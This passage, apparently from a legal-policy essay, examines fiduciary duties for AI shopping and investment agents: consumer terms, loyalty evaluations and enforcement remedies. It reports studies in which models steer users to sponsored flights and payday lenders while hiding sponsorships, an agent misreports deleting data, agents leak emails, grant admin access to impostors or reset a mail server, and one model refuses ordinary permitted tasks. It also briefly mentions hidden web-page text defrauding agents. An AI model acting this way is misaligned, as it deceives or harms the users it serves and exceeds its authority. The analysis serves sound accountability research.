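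Regulators can also act against unfair terms. Under US law, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. Banks can reasonably defend their terms because they did not choose the software, cannot inspect it, and may not know what the user told it to do. Users can avoid the risk by not using a software agent, but those who use one have no practical way to detect hidden text on a web page. The agent's provider is in the best position to prevent that kind of fraud, yet providers' terms often put the risk on users too. A regulator that wanted to reduce fraud would have good reason to make providers bear more of these losses, instead of only moving them from customers to banks.

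British and European consumers have more protection against such terms. Under the UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015, an unfair term does not bind a consumer, and a company cannot exclude its liability for providing a service without reasonable care. A clause making the user "solely responsible" for everything the provider's program does would therefore probably not protect a careless provider. EU law also makes unfair standard terms non-binding on consumers. US courts can refuse to enforce an unconscionable term but do so less readily.

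Even users with a good claim may find it hard to pursue. Wells Fargo's agreement requires arbitration for most disputes and bars class actions, so 10,000 customers who each lost $2,000 to the same trick would each have to bring a separate claim. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act makes individual claims somewhat more practical, because a bank that violates it must pay a successful consumer's legal fees as well as the loss. A user who brings a carelessness claim against the provider usually has to pay their own lawyer.

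## Fiduciary duties as instructions to a model, and how well models follow them

Telling language models to serve only their users makes most of them more loyal, but not reliably loyal. In one 2026 test, two of OpenAI's models favoured a sponsor more often after receiving that instruction. This matters to any provider that owes fiduciary duties, because it must carry out most of them through its software. Some researchers also see fiduciary duty as a partial answer to the general AI safety problem of how to tell a program what people want when nobody can foresee every situation it will meet.

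### The argument for giving a model a standard

Nay (2023), in *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries*, sets out the argument most fully. It has five steps:

1. Nobody can write down in advance what a program should do in every situation.
2. The law has the same problem with people, and deals with it partly through open standards such as "reasonable care" and "fiduciary duty".
3. Courts have applied these standards for centuries, so their decisions show what the standards require in particular circumstances.
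4. A language model can learn from those decisions.
5. An instruction to act as a fiduciary therefore conveys what the user wants better than a list of rules would.

The comparison with human law draws on Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019). Economists call a contract incomplete if it does not specify what the parties must do in every circumstance. Nearly all contracts are incomplete, but they still work because courts and shared customs fill the gaps. A reward function, the score that a program learns to maximise, has similar gaps, but the program has no customs to fill them with unless someone builds those customs in.

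Nay imagines a woman who asks a program to maximise her expected wealth at retirement. It takes enormous risks, because a small chance of a fortune raises the average. Its designers then tell it to maximise the probability that she has enough to live on comfortably. It then makes her rich on paper, but she cannot sell the assets without driving down their price. In the third version she also tells the program to serve as her fiduciary, and Nay expects it to work out that she needs money she can spend. Nay did not run any of these programs, so the story illustrates the argument but is not evidence for it.

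Even simple rules can be less clear than they look. In an experiment that Nay cites, 52 programmers each wrote code to enforce ordinary speed limits, and their programs issued significantly different tickets for the same driving data. Nay also thinks AI changes how hard standards are to use compared with rules. People find a standard harder to apply than a rule because they cannot be sure what a court will decide later. For a model, most of the work of using a standard is done in training, after which it can apply the standard to situations nobody listed.

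*AI Loyalty* (Aguirre et al., 2020) proposed loyalty as a design goal. It defines a system as loyal to the degree that its design minimises conflicts of interest, makes the remaining ones transparent and gives priority to the user. The proposal is about how companies build products, so it does not depend on a model understanding any law.

### Weak points in the argument

Nobody can list every case, but a rule is safer for the cases that are easy to list. For example, a wallet that cannot pay out more than 200 dollars a day limits the loss even if the model has misunderstood everything else.

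Court decisions are also a biased sample of what fiduciaries do. Judges see disputes that someone thought worth a lawsuit and the parties did not settle. They rarely see an adviser who asked sensible questions and bought a suitable fund. The standard varies with the role. US courts seldom second-guess a company director who had no conflict and took care to be informed, but they expect much more of a trustee. "Invest this as a prudent trustee of my retirement savings would" is therefore a better instruction than "Act as a fiduciary", which does not specify the role the user means.

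A more serious weakness is that understanding a standard does not make anyone follow it. A lawyer who steals from clients usually knows the duty of loyalty. Nay proposes training models on courts' judgments of past conduct, but this does not remove the problems the standard was supposed to solve. *Fiduciary AI for the Future of Brain-Technology Interactions* (2025) warns that a model trained this way might pursue a proxy for the user's interest, or follow the duty in familiar cases and fail in a new one.

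Following a user's instructions can also conflict with serving the user's best interests. Suppose a user tells a software agent to put all 10,000 dollars into one obscure token. A good human adviser would explain the risk and, if the client insisted, would usually either comply or resign. A model told only to act as a "fiduciary" might refuse, or might buy the token without comment. The provider has to decide which instructions the model should question and when it should comply if the user insists.

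Loyalty to the user also does nothing to protect other people. Nay gives the example of a program that bets against shares that would fall after a plane crash, then causes the crash. Nay argues that legal standards, unlike plain language, have a built-in aim of reducing harm to others. This is true of law as a whole but much less true of fiduciary duty. Criminal law forbids crashing the plane, but a fiduciary duty to the investor protects only the investor, who would profit from the crash.

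In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe and co-authors propose that developers design software agents to obey a broad range of laws. They warn of "AI henchmen", loyal programs that would break the law for their users. Cheong, Hua and colleagues similarly note in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that a program could be dangerous if undivided loyalty to one user led it to ignore its provider's safety rules.

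A program can obey the law and still fail to protect its user. If a provider owes its users no duty of loyalty, a law-abiding program could often steer them to a sponsor's more expensive product, as long as it did not deceive them. A program that is only loyal might trade on inside information for its user. Users and everyone else would be safer with a program that aims to be both loyal and lawful and puts the law first when they conflict. Similarly, human agents have no duty to follow an unlawful instruction.

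### A design procedure for providers

Benthall and Shekman, in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, treat fiduciary duty as a task for the system's designer instead of a phrase in its prompt. Their procedure has six steps, which a provider that invests users' money could apply as follows:

1. **Context:** establish what the service is for and which legal duties come with it. Investing someone's savings carries different duties from ordering groceries.
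2. **Identification:** decide who the principals are. The user is one, and a spouse who shares the account may be another.
3. **Assessment:** find out what is in their best interests, such as when they need the money and how much they can afford to lose.
4. **Aggregation:** decide how to combine the interests of several principals. If the program sells the same token for 1,000 users, those whose orders go first may get a better price.
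5. **Loyalty:** make the system pursue those interests and not the provider's.
6. **Care:** make it do so competently, with testing and security that suit the context.

An auditor can use the same steps to examine a finished system. *Robo-Advisors Beyond Automation* (2025) sets similar requirements for financial planning, including a deep understanding of the client's needs, incentives that align the provider with the client, and equitable treatment of clients.

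The procedure's main advantage is that it makes the provider answer questions it might prefer to leave open, such as whose order goes first. The hardest step is assessment, because the provider still has to work out what each user's best interests are. A provider that completes all six steps also turns much of the standard into specific rules, so in practice the choice between rules and standards is less stark than Nay's argument suggests.

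### Whether models can recognise a breach

Nay also tested whether models could predict how courts judge fiduciaries. He started with more than 18,000 US court opinions from 2018 to 2022 that mentioned a breach of fiduciary duty, and kept the 1,000 that discussed such duties most extensively. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 converted each opinion into a series of steps, each recording the circumstances, what someone did, and whether the court viewed it positively or negatively. Nay removed the opinions for which the model had low confidence in its output, which left just over 500, with a median of seven steps each. He then gave several models the circumstances and the action and asked them to predict the court's view.

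A small GPT-3 model from 2020 was right 27% of the time. The version of GPT-3 that preceded GPT-3.5 scored 73%, and GPT-3.5 scored 78%. Always giving the same answer would have scored about 50%. The models could also answer "unsure", which never counted as correct. This may explain the oldest model's low score.

These scores probably overstate what the models understood. GPT-3.5 wrote the labels and then got the highest score on them, and Nay published the results before a planned review by paralegals. The wording can also reveal the answer. In his sample case, about M&T Bank's retirement plan, one action reads that the bank "failed to monitor the Plan's investments", and a model could guess the court's view from the word "failed". Several steps in that case describe what the plaintiffs alleged, and the court may not have decided whether any of those allegations were true.

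The models tested are several generations old, and current ones would very likely do better. But the experiment measured only whether a model could recognise other people's disloyalty, not whether it would act loyally itself.

### Loyalty to the terms of a contract

*Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026), commissioned by Stanford's Loyal Agents project, tested how a model behaves when it has duties of its own. Greenwood measured loyalty to a written contract instead of loyalty under fiduciary law, partly because companies generally do not promise fiduciary loyalty. In April 2026 he reviewed the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok and found none that accepted a duty of loyalty. Contract terms are also easier to score, because a transcript can show whether a program disclosed a commission but not whether it acted in good faith.

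A company that builds a product on one of these models can still accept such duties in its own terms. Greenwood notes, for example, that software companies serving law firms often agree to act as the firms' confidential agents so that the firms' clients keep legal privilege.

He tested GPT-4o mini, a small and by then fairly old OpenAI model. Its instructions contained the contract's duties and an imaginary user's limits, such as 200 dollars per purchase and a list of approved shops. It responded to 47 requests, 40 in consumer settings and 7 in business settings. Simple programs checked for particular behaviour, such as asking the user to confirm a purchase. He used a larger model, GPT-4o, to judge whether each response matched a description of what a loyal agent should do.

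GPT-4o mini passed 33 of the 40 consumer scenarios and all 7 business ones. It was too cautious in each of the seven it failed. For example, it would not estimate the value of a 2018 Honda Civic or recommend a restaurant, because it treated its list of approved shops as a list of everything it was allowed to do. Greenwood concludes that a prompt full of duties and warnings also needs an instruction to carry out permitted tasks.

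The results provide little evidence about loyalty, because the automated check for conflicts of interest applied to only three scenarios. The model passed all three, but a model that fails half of these tests would pass three in a row one time in eight. Another scenario was meant to involve a 5% referral commission on project-management software. The model refused to help choose the software, and the check recorded the scenario as not applicable.

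Some of the scoring is debatable too. The model passed the confirmation check in all 47 scenarios, including some where it refused to do anything and so had nothing to confirm. It failed one scenario because it declined to produce a credit report on a named man for a bank, though a careful human agent might well have declined too.

### Assistants with a sponsor

A test of loyalty is more informative if the model has a reason to favour someone else. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models acting as the assistant on a flight-booking website. The system prompt encouraged the assistant to favour three sponsoring airlines but did not require it to. When a customer asked for a flight from New York to Mumbai, the assistant could recommend a sponsored flight for 1,200 to 1,500 dollars or a similar one for 500 to 700. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive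 flight more than half the time.

The researchers also tested the assistant with customers who had already chosen a flight with another airline. Many models brought up a sponsored alternative anyway. They made no false statements about either flight, but on average they failed to disclose the sponsorship about 65% of the time. In a third test, a user in serious financial trouble asked for advice, and the system prompt encouraged models to promote payday lenders if this was necessary for the user's benefit.

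| Model | Recommended the expensive sponsored flight | Did not disclose the sponsorship, when it brought up a sponsored alternative | Recommended a payday lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | About 37% | Over 60% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 89% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | About 70% | Over 60% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 98% | 0 to 1% |

A model can be loyal in one respect and not in another. Of these four, Claude 4.5 Opus was the least likely to recommend the sponsor's flight or a harmful loan, but it almost never revealed the sponsorship. A human agent who failed to disclose a sponsorship would not have the customer's valid consent to the conflict of interest.

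To find out what influenced the models, Wu and colleagues varied the customer's wealth and the website's commission and fitted an equation to the recommendations. In simplified form, it is:

log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α − β × (extra price ÷ customer's wealth) + γ × commission

Here α is the model's general tendency to favour the sponsor, β is its sensitivity to the cost for the customer, and γ is its sensitivity to what the website earns. A loyal assistant would have a very low α and a γ of zero. Most models had a moderate or high α and a positive β, while γ was less consistent. This suggests that they tended to favour the sponsor because the prompt mentioned it, and did so somewhat less if the extra cost would hurt the customer. They do not seem to have been mainly weighing the website's profit against the customer's loss. However, a model that nearly always recommends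 the sponsor can hardly recommend it more often when the commission rises, so the test may understate γ.

The researchers then told the models to act only in the customer's interest, which is close to a fiduciary instruction. Most models became more loyal, but many still recommended the sponsored flight some of the time. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended it more than before, often over 90% of the time. Claude 4.5 Opus, without extended reasoning, recommended it much less even when told to serve only the company. Newer models have since been released and may respond differently. But a provider cannot assume that an instruction to be loyal will work as intended, especially if another sentence in the prompt favours a sponsor.

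View from the Wing's *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights* objects that the study shows only that models follow instructions, not that any real chatbot steers its customers. The travel blog adds that the cheapest flight is not always the best, and that a richer customer might reasonably pay more for a better airline. The models did recommend the sponsored flight more often to customers who seemed well off (64% of the time) than to those who seemed poor (49%). But the researchers chose the sponsors at random, so better airlines cannot explain the general preference for sponsored flights. The first objection is correct, but it should not reassure users, because it means that a provider can make a comparison service favor sponsors by adding one sentence that users never see.

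*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the tests on two older OpenAI models and ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time, but only 1.0% of the time when the customer asked for a neutral comparison table first. The same request reduced the OpenAI models' rate from 53% to zero.

This is some evidence against the claim that a standard works better than a rule, because asking models for one specific step did far more than telling them to serve the customer. The comparison is not exact, since the two studies used mostly different models and only the table request came from the customer. A table also does not help someone who asks for advice about debt and never thinks to compare lenders. The open-weight models promoted payday lenders in 958 of 1,000 trials. A provider could require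 its program to list every offer, with prices and commissions, before buying anything, even if the user does not ask for a list.

### Bias without a sponsor

Models can favour one company without being told to. *The Quiet Bundling* describes tests in which coding assistants chose which company's AI service to build into a program. Claude used Anthropic's software kit more than 80% of the time, and OpenAI's Codex used OpenAI's essentially every time. When told that the other company's service was better, Codex mostly switched but Claude did not. Because the user pays for the service, this resembles self-dealing by the developer. The cause could be innocent, perhaps that a model was trained on more of its own developer's documentation, but the user may still pay too much.

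*Incumbent Advantage* (2026) found that models recommending skincare chose a well-known brand every time over new brands with otherwise identical products. No one paid for this preference, so it is closer to a failure of care than of loyalty. A model with the same preference could put a user's savings into a well-known fund when a cheaper one holds the same shares.

A program can also harm its user by revealing too much. Users describe themselves and their preferences to a shopping program, which then deals with sellers. *When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026) argues that sellers can infer from the program's behaviour how much the user is willing to pay, even if the program never states a figure. A human agent who let the other side learn the client's limit would be a poor negotiator, even if loyal to the client.

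### Disclosure, care and obedience

Cheong and colleagues collect evidence, mostly from other researchers' studies, that software agents fall short of all the main duties of a legal agent. Many of the most striking examples come from a 2026 study by Shapira and co-authors:

- **Loyalty:** software agents disclosed 124 emails, containing bank account details and medical records among other things, after someone other than the owner described the request as urgent.
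- **Disclosure:** one agent assured a researcher that it had deleted certain names. It had removed them from a memory file, but they were still in the current session.
- **Care:** one agent reset an entire mail server in order to delete a single email.
- **Obedience:** one agent gave administrator access to someone who had merely copied the owner's display name.

Other studies they cite suggest that these were not isolated accidents. Tests of 14 leading software agents found that their accuracy improved more than their reliability over 18 months, so an agent that could do a task often failed on another attempt. In a study of coding tasks, the amount of text a model processed, which determines the cost, varied up to 30-fold between runs of the same task. Models also underestimated this cost in advance, so they cannot easily warn users what a job will cost.

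Most of these agents had nothing to gain, unlike a broker who takes a secret commission. Cheong and colleagues argue that human agents are careful partly because they fear lawsuits and damage to their reputations, whereas a program's caution has to come from its training, its instructions or outside controls. They conclude that software agents are not ready to be legal agents.

US law does not allow software to be a legal agent, so the evidence mainly matters for what providers must do to meet their own duties. Better instructions would not reliably have prevented these failures. A separate system that verified the owner's identity before releasing emails or changing permissions could have stopped two of them, and a limit on destructive commands could have saved the mail server.

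### What a passed test would show about real money

Passing a loyalty test shows that a model can behave loyally in the situations tested, with the instructions it had. This helps a provider choose between models, but it is weak evidence about rare failures. If a model never favours the sponsor in 100 trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, which would mean 30,000 disloyal purchases a month for a provider that handles a million. To be reasonably confident that the rate is below one in 10,000, the provider would need about 30,000 trials without a failure.

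Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, examined 1,536 responses from ChatGPT, Gemini and Google Search to real requests for product advice, and found that the recommended products often changed when they repeated a request. ChatGPT expressed a personal preference in 79% of the responses that recommended products, compared with 7% for Gemini. Users may therefore get a confident personal recommendation that would have been different if they had asked again.

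Scores also depend on how researchers run the test. When Maier and colleagues first tried to reproduce the flight experiment, they measured a sponsored rate of 4.7%, while the original study implied about 65%. They had capped the judging model's output so tightly that it reached the cap during hidden reasoning and returned no verdict. A provider that made the same mistake could sincerely but wrongly report that its program was loyal.

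Even an accurate result can go out of date quickly. Maier and colleagues found that GPT-4o favoured the sponsor less often than the original study had suggested, and they think the most likely reason is that OpenAI had changed the model without changing its name. Lange argues more broadly that a company's control over its assistant raises questions that observing the assistant at any one moment cannot settle. A provider could pass an audit and add a sponsor to the system prompt later the same day.

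A provider can also breach its own duties even when its model behaves well. A program that always bought the cheapest item could pass every test described here, even if its provider secretly kept a commission from the seller. Nor does one bad purchase prove a breach of the duty of care. Erickson compares an AI fiduciary to a child's guardian, who must act in the child's best interests but whom few people expect to be perfect.

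The shopping tests by Greenwood, Wu and Maier scored what the model wrote and involved no completed purchases, so they could not detect a program placing an order after writing that it would wait for approval. A more realistic version of the A/B test that the SEC suggested would use a real account with a small balance. The provider could then compare what the program spent under each condition instead of relying on another model's rating of its answers.

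A failed test can be stronger evidence than a passed one, because a provider that has seen its program recommend the sponsor's flight half the time cannot credibly claim that it did not know about the bias when it asked users for consent.

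## Whether the duties can be enforced

Courts and regulators can enforce fiduciary duties against the companies behind software agents, but the usual remedies are too weak to deter breaches that users are unlikely to notice. Enforcement requires a liable party, a detectable breach, proof that satisfies a court, and a remedy that makes the breach unprofitable.

Sitkoff argues in *An Economic Theory of Fiduciary Law* (2014) that the core function of fiduciary duty is deterrence. Because a client cannot watch every decision, the law lets the fiduciary act freely and lets the client challenge decisions afterwards. When a software agent holds the assets, the threat of a challenge has to deter the provider rather than the software.

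Suppose a provider that owes its users fiduciary duties tells its shopping program to favour certain sellers and secretly collects $4 from those sellers on each of a million purchases.

### Finding a defendant

The defendant is obvious in this example, but much less so when an anonymous operator runs the program or when users download free code and run it themselves. Someone who publishes code and never deals with its users probably owes them no fiduciary duty.

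Genasci Smith and colleagues propose a partial solution to the problem of anonymous operators. Software agents would carry verified digital credentials, letting a bank or shop check who the user is, which company controls the agent and what the user has authorised. Banks could then refuse agents with no responsible company behind them. A blockchain would still accept any valid signature, so users who send tokens to a program without a provider would remain unprotected.

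### Detecting a $4 breach

Few users would notice a $4 commission, and almost nobody would sue over one. A class action makes suing worthwhile by combining a million such claims into one worth $4 million, but someone must discover the commission first. Genasci Smith and colleagues therefore conclude that private lawsuits alone would not hold companies to account.

Investigators have one advantage with software because the same hidden instruction affects every user. A single discovery can therefore expose the whole scheme, if somebody follows up the resulting complaint. If a million purchases each had an independent one-in-a-million chance of prompting an investigation, the chance of at least one investigation would be about 63%.

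Regulators can enforce the duties without waiting for complaints. *Fiduciary Principles in AI* (Boine, 2023) proposes that Congress let an agency develop measures of loyalty, conduct routine and surprise audits, and punish breaches with fines or restrictions on a company's operations. Auditors should also examine stored records of past system prompts, since a provider can change its prompt between audits.

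The FTC can already act against unfair or deceptive practices, but its AI cases have mostly concerned exaggerated marketing, such as DoNotPay's claims about its "AI lawyer", rather than hidden conflicts of interest.

Genasci Smith and colleagues also want companies to report incidents to the FTC when a software agent acts without authority, causes financial damage or departs from instructions in a major and harmful way. These reports would probably reveal more careless errors than secret commissions, because a provider that hides payments is unlikely to report itself and a $4 overpayment would hardly count as a major departure from instructions.

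Employees are a better source of information than clients. At both AXA Rosenberg and Two Sigma, employees knew about the problem long before clients did. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in cases with more than $1 million in sanctions.

### Proving disloyalty

Boine notes that in many US states a breach of loyalty depends on the fiduciary's intention. In a 2006 case, Wisconsin's Supreme Court gave the example of a lawyer who is negligent but not disloyal because he carelessly drafts a will that fails to save tax as the client wanted. Boine expects judges to look at what a company designed its AI system to do. That approach works if the system prompt names the sponsors, but less well for a general-purpose model with no single designed goal, or for a preference that the model acquired in training. A provider could also disguise its aim, for example by telling the system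 to prefer sellers with "partner checkout" when only sellers that pay commissions have it.

Intention matters less for the $4 commission. Under the strict no-profit rule, Boardman had to give up his profit even though he acted in good faith. Bank records can also show that a provider received the commission. Proof is harder if nobody paid the provider, for example if its program favours the provider's own token.

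A court can still detect favouritism without knowing the model's reasons, because an expert can run an A/B test. Suppose the model chooses a token in 700 of 1,000 trials when the provider issued it, but in only 150 of 1,000 when the expert attributes the same token to another company. Chance cannot plausibly explain that difference. The expert needs the exact model version, the instructions and the offers the program saw, so the law should require providers to keep all of these. A provider that licenses its model would need a contract that stops the developer from deleting old versions. US courts can already penalise a party that deliberately destroys evidence, including by telling a jury to assume that the evidence was unfavourable to that party.

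Another option is to judge the program by its results. Sitkoff warns that results are weak evidence about a single decision. A house may fail to sell because the estate agent was lazy, the owner asked too much or the market fell, and a single bad investment can also have several causes. Results across many purchases are stronger evidence. If 10,000 users paid an average of $4 more for identical goods whenever the seller paid a commission, bad luck would not be a believable explanation.

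Providers may object that their prompts and logs are trade secrets. The NYU Information Law Institute's *AI and Accountability* page says that secrecy claims about AI are often overstated and strategic, and recommends disclosure in stages to particular audiences. A court could give the full logs to an independent expert and give each user only the records of their own purchases.

Fiduciary law also makes disloyalty easier to prove by shifting the burden. Once a user shows that the provider had a conflict of interest, the provider generally has to prove that it disclosed the conflict and obtained valid consent. Kelly (2022) explains in *On Disgorgement and Punitive Damages in Trust Law* that the economists Robert Cooter and Bradley Freedman saw this as a response to the difficulty of catching disloyal fiduciaries. The law presumes disloyalty from the conflict, so the client does not have to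 prove what the fiduciary was thinking. The rule suits software well because only the provider has the logs.

### Remedies for a hidden gain

Compensation puts users back where they would have been without the breach. If the program always found the lowest price anyway, users lost nothing, so a provider that owed only compensation would keep the whole $4 million.

**Disgorgement** means surrendering the profit, whether or not anyone lost money. The U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously in *Sripetch v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026) that the SEC can obtain it without proving that investors lost money. One of the older cases the Court relied on concerned a man who showed tourists a cave, about a third of which was under his neighbour's land. The neighbour could not reach the cave from his own property, but a Kentucky court awarded him a third of the profits.

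Disgorgement is already an important remedy in practice. The SEC obtained orders for $10.8 billion in disgorgement and interest in fiscal year 2025, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Supreme Court Rejects Investor Loss Requirement for SEC Disgorgement* (2026).

Disgorgement also gives fiduciaries a reason to be open with beneficiaries. In Kelly's example, a trustee secretly rents trust property to himself. He gains $120 and the beneficiary loses $100. If he only had to compensate the beneficiary, he would still be $20 ahead. If he had to surrender all $120, he would do better to ask permission first, pay the full rent and lawfully keep the $20.

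A claimant has to show only roughly how much a fiduciary secretly received, and the fiduciary then has to prove any expenses it wants to deduct, according to the law firm Severson & Werson. If users show that a provider secretly received about $6 million in commissions, and the provider says it spent $2 million on costs, the provider must prove the $2 million.

A constructive trust is a remedy in which a court treats the wrongdoer as holding particular property for the claimant. Albert's *National Survey of Disgorgement Law* describes how the Supreme Court imposed one in 1980 on the profits of a CIA officer's book. The book revealed nothing classified, but he had published it without the approval his contract required. The remedy was appropriate because ordinary damages were too uncertain or too small to deter such a breach.

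If the provider used the $4 million to buy tokens that are now worth $12 million, a constructive trust would let users claim the tokens themselves, ahead of the provider's ordinary creditors. The UK Supreme Court applied this rule to a secret commission in 2014, when a hotel's seller had paid €10 million to the buyers' agent. But landlords and suppliers who did nothing wrong would get less if the provider failed.

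### How large a penalty would have to be

Suppose there is a 5% chance that anyone detects the secret commissions, and that the provider then only has to surrender its $4 million. Its expected loss is $200,000, so its expected gain is still $3.8 million.

Kelly's solution is to divide the gain by the chance of detection. The provider would have to pay $4 million ÷ 0.05 = $80 million, made up of the $4 million profit and a $76 million penalty. A 95% chance of keeping $4 million is worth $3.8 million, and a 5% chance of paying a $76 million penalty costs $3.8 million, so the expected gain is zero. In general:

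penalty = gain × (1 − chance of detection) ÷ chance of detection

| Chance of detection | Expected gain if the provider only surrenders its profit | Penalty that removes the expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $3.8 million | $76 million |
| 20% | $3.2 million | $16 million |
| 50% | $2 million | $4 million |
| 80% | $800,000 | $1 million |
| 95% | $200,000 | about $211,000 |

If mandatory logs and audits raised the chance of detection from 5% to 50%, the necessary penalty would fall from $76 million to $4 million. Better detection is also more realistic than a penalty of 19 times the gain, because very large penalties are hard to obtain under US law.

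Courts traditionally did not award punitive damages for breach of trust, although some now do if the breach is "egregious". Kelly thinks the damages should instead be a multiple of the compensation that depends on how hard the breach was to detect, so a hidden $4 commission may need a larger multiple than an obvious theft. The Supreme Court has suggested that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation, though it has said a higher ratio may be justified if the harm is hard to detect. Punitive damages of nine times the gain, on top of compensation, would be enough to deter a breach only if the chance of detection was at least 10%.

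The SEC cannot use disgorgement to impose such a multiple, because disgorgement covers only net profits. It must seek a civil penalty, which gives the defendant the right to a jury. Justice Clarence Thomas argued in *Sripetch* that disgorgement itself now requires a jury, and lower courts disagree about this. In the Schwab settlement, the penalty was about 2.6 times the disgorgement and interest. By this arithmetic, those payments together would remove the expected gain only if the SEC had at least a 28% chance of catching the conduct.

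Companies also fear losing customers, which the calculation leaves out. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, support large penalties when a wrongdoer has a significant chance of escaping liability, but warn that a company's shareholders and customers often pay instead of the employees responsible. Kelly cites the law professor Samuel Bray, who argues that punitive damages would mostly deter trustees who are already cautious.

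Penalties for secret commissions carry little risk of deterring too much, because a provider can avoid them by disclosing the commissions and obtaining consent. The risk is greater with penalties for carelessness, because a provider that faced a huge penalty for every bad investment might make its program too cautious to be useful.

### Providers that cannot pay

A start-up with $20 million in total, including its secret gain, cannot pay $80 million. The threat of a court taking all $20 million would remove the expected gain only if the chance of detection was at least 20%.

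Legislators could require providers to keep a minimum amount of capital, which would be available for any kind of claim but would make it harder for small companies to compete. They could also require a bond, under which a third party pays up to a fixed sum if the provider steals from its users. US pension law already requires most people who handle a plan's money to have a bond for at least 10% of it, normally up to $500,000 per plan. At the same percentage, a provider that held $10,000 for each of 1,000 users would have a $1 million bond for $10 million of users' money. Keeping the money with a separate custodian would protect users better against theft.

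Insurance is most useful for honest errors. Policies usually exclude deliberate wrongdoing, and US courts often refuse to let companies insure against having to return improper gains. An insurer might therefore pay for a coding error like AXA Rosenberg's but not for secret commissions. This limit is reasonable, because a provider that could insure its illegal profits would have little reason to give them up.

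### Disclaimers and arbitration clauses

Sitkoff explains that parties can change most fiduciary duties by agreement, but cannot authorise a fiduciary to act in bad faith. In a 2002 Delaware case, a trust's terms provided that its trustees' decisions were "not subject to review by any court", but the state's Supreme Court reviewed them because a trust without enforceable duties amounts to a gift to the trustee.

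If a provider is allowed to use its power without regard to the user's benefit, it is not the user's legal agent. Its terms might honestly describe it as a seller, but a court should be sceptical of that description if the company's advertising calls its program "your personal shopper".

Arbitration clauses are a bigger obstacle because they leave the duty in place but make it uneconomic to enforce. Since 2011 the Supreme Court has generally upheld clauses that bar class actions, and a private arbitration over $4 is not worth pursuing for one user. Lawyers sometimes respond by filing thousands of arbitration claims at once, because the company often has to pay far more than $4 in fees on each. Regulators can also act, because a user's agreement to arbitrate does not bind them.

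### Other ways to deal with the same conduct

The table compares fiduciary duty with other ways to hold a provider responsible for a secret commission that cost the user nothing and for a careless investment that lost $5,000.

| Approach | Secret $4 commission | Careless investment |
|---|---|---|
| Fiduciary duty | The provider surrenders the $4 | The provider pays $5,000 |
| Product liability | Nothing | Probably nothing |
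| Negligence | Nothing | $5,000, if the court allows a claim for purely financial loss |
| Licensing | The regulator can fine or suspend the provider | The regulator can fine or suspend the provider |
| Detailed conduct rules | Depends on whether a rule covers the payment | Depends on whether a rule covers the investment |

Product liability is attractive because the injured person does not have to prove carelessness, but it mainly covers physical injury and damage to property. New EU rules that apply from 9 December 2026 treat software as a product, but they also do not cover purely financial losses. It is also odd to call a program defective when it steers users to sponsors as its provider intended.

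Negligence law overlaps with the fiduciary's duty of care, but it does not cover profits that harm nobody. Licensing can work before anyone loses money, since a regulator can require logs, audits and capital before a provider opens. But it does not by itself compensate users, and a slow regulator could keep good products off the market. Licensing would work best to make fiduciary duties enforceable, not to replace them.

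Consumer Reports' *A Trust Governance Layer for AI Agents* discusses a voluntary alternative, a "Loyal Agent" trustmark. Workshop participants disagreed about whether to have one standard of loyalty or three tiers, and had not settled who would award the mark. The mark could help careful buyers, and a provider that displayed it falsely might be liable for deception, but the least loyal providers would not apply for it.

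### When a standard works better than a rule

Detailed rules are easy to apply, but companies can look for ways around them. If a rule bans commissions, sellers might pay "marketing fees" instead. An open standard such as loyalty would cover both, but it is harder to apply and to predict.

Sitkoff argues that fiduciary law combines general duties with specific rules for common situations, and so gets the benefits of both. The specific rules require trustees, for example, to keep adequate records and not to mix trust property with their own. A beneficiary can rely on a specific rule when it applies, and on the general duty when a trustee has found a way around the rule.

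Standards are most useful when a job requires discretion. The *Fiduciary duties* entry in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law makes this point by comparing people who merely hold property for others with investment managers. The law can easily specify a property holder's services in advance, but an investment manager's services depend on future circumstances. For software agents, this suggests fixed rules for custody, spending limits, record-keeping and disclosing commissions, and a general standard of care for choosing investments.

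A full hearing about whether a program invested prudently may be worthwhile for someone's retirement savings but not for a $25 overpayment, so rules are better for small amounts. They are also better when a judgment would come too late, for example because the payment is irreversible and the provider has no money.

Sitkoff's account depends on courts deciding enough cases to make the general duties predictable. The main disputes about automated investing ended in settlements, and arbitration will keep many future disputes private, so providers still have to rely mostly on regulators' orders and guidance.
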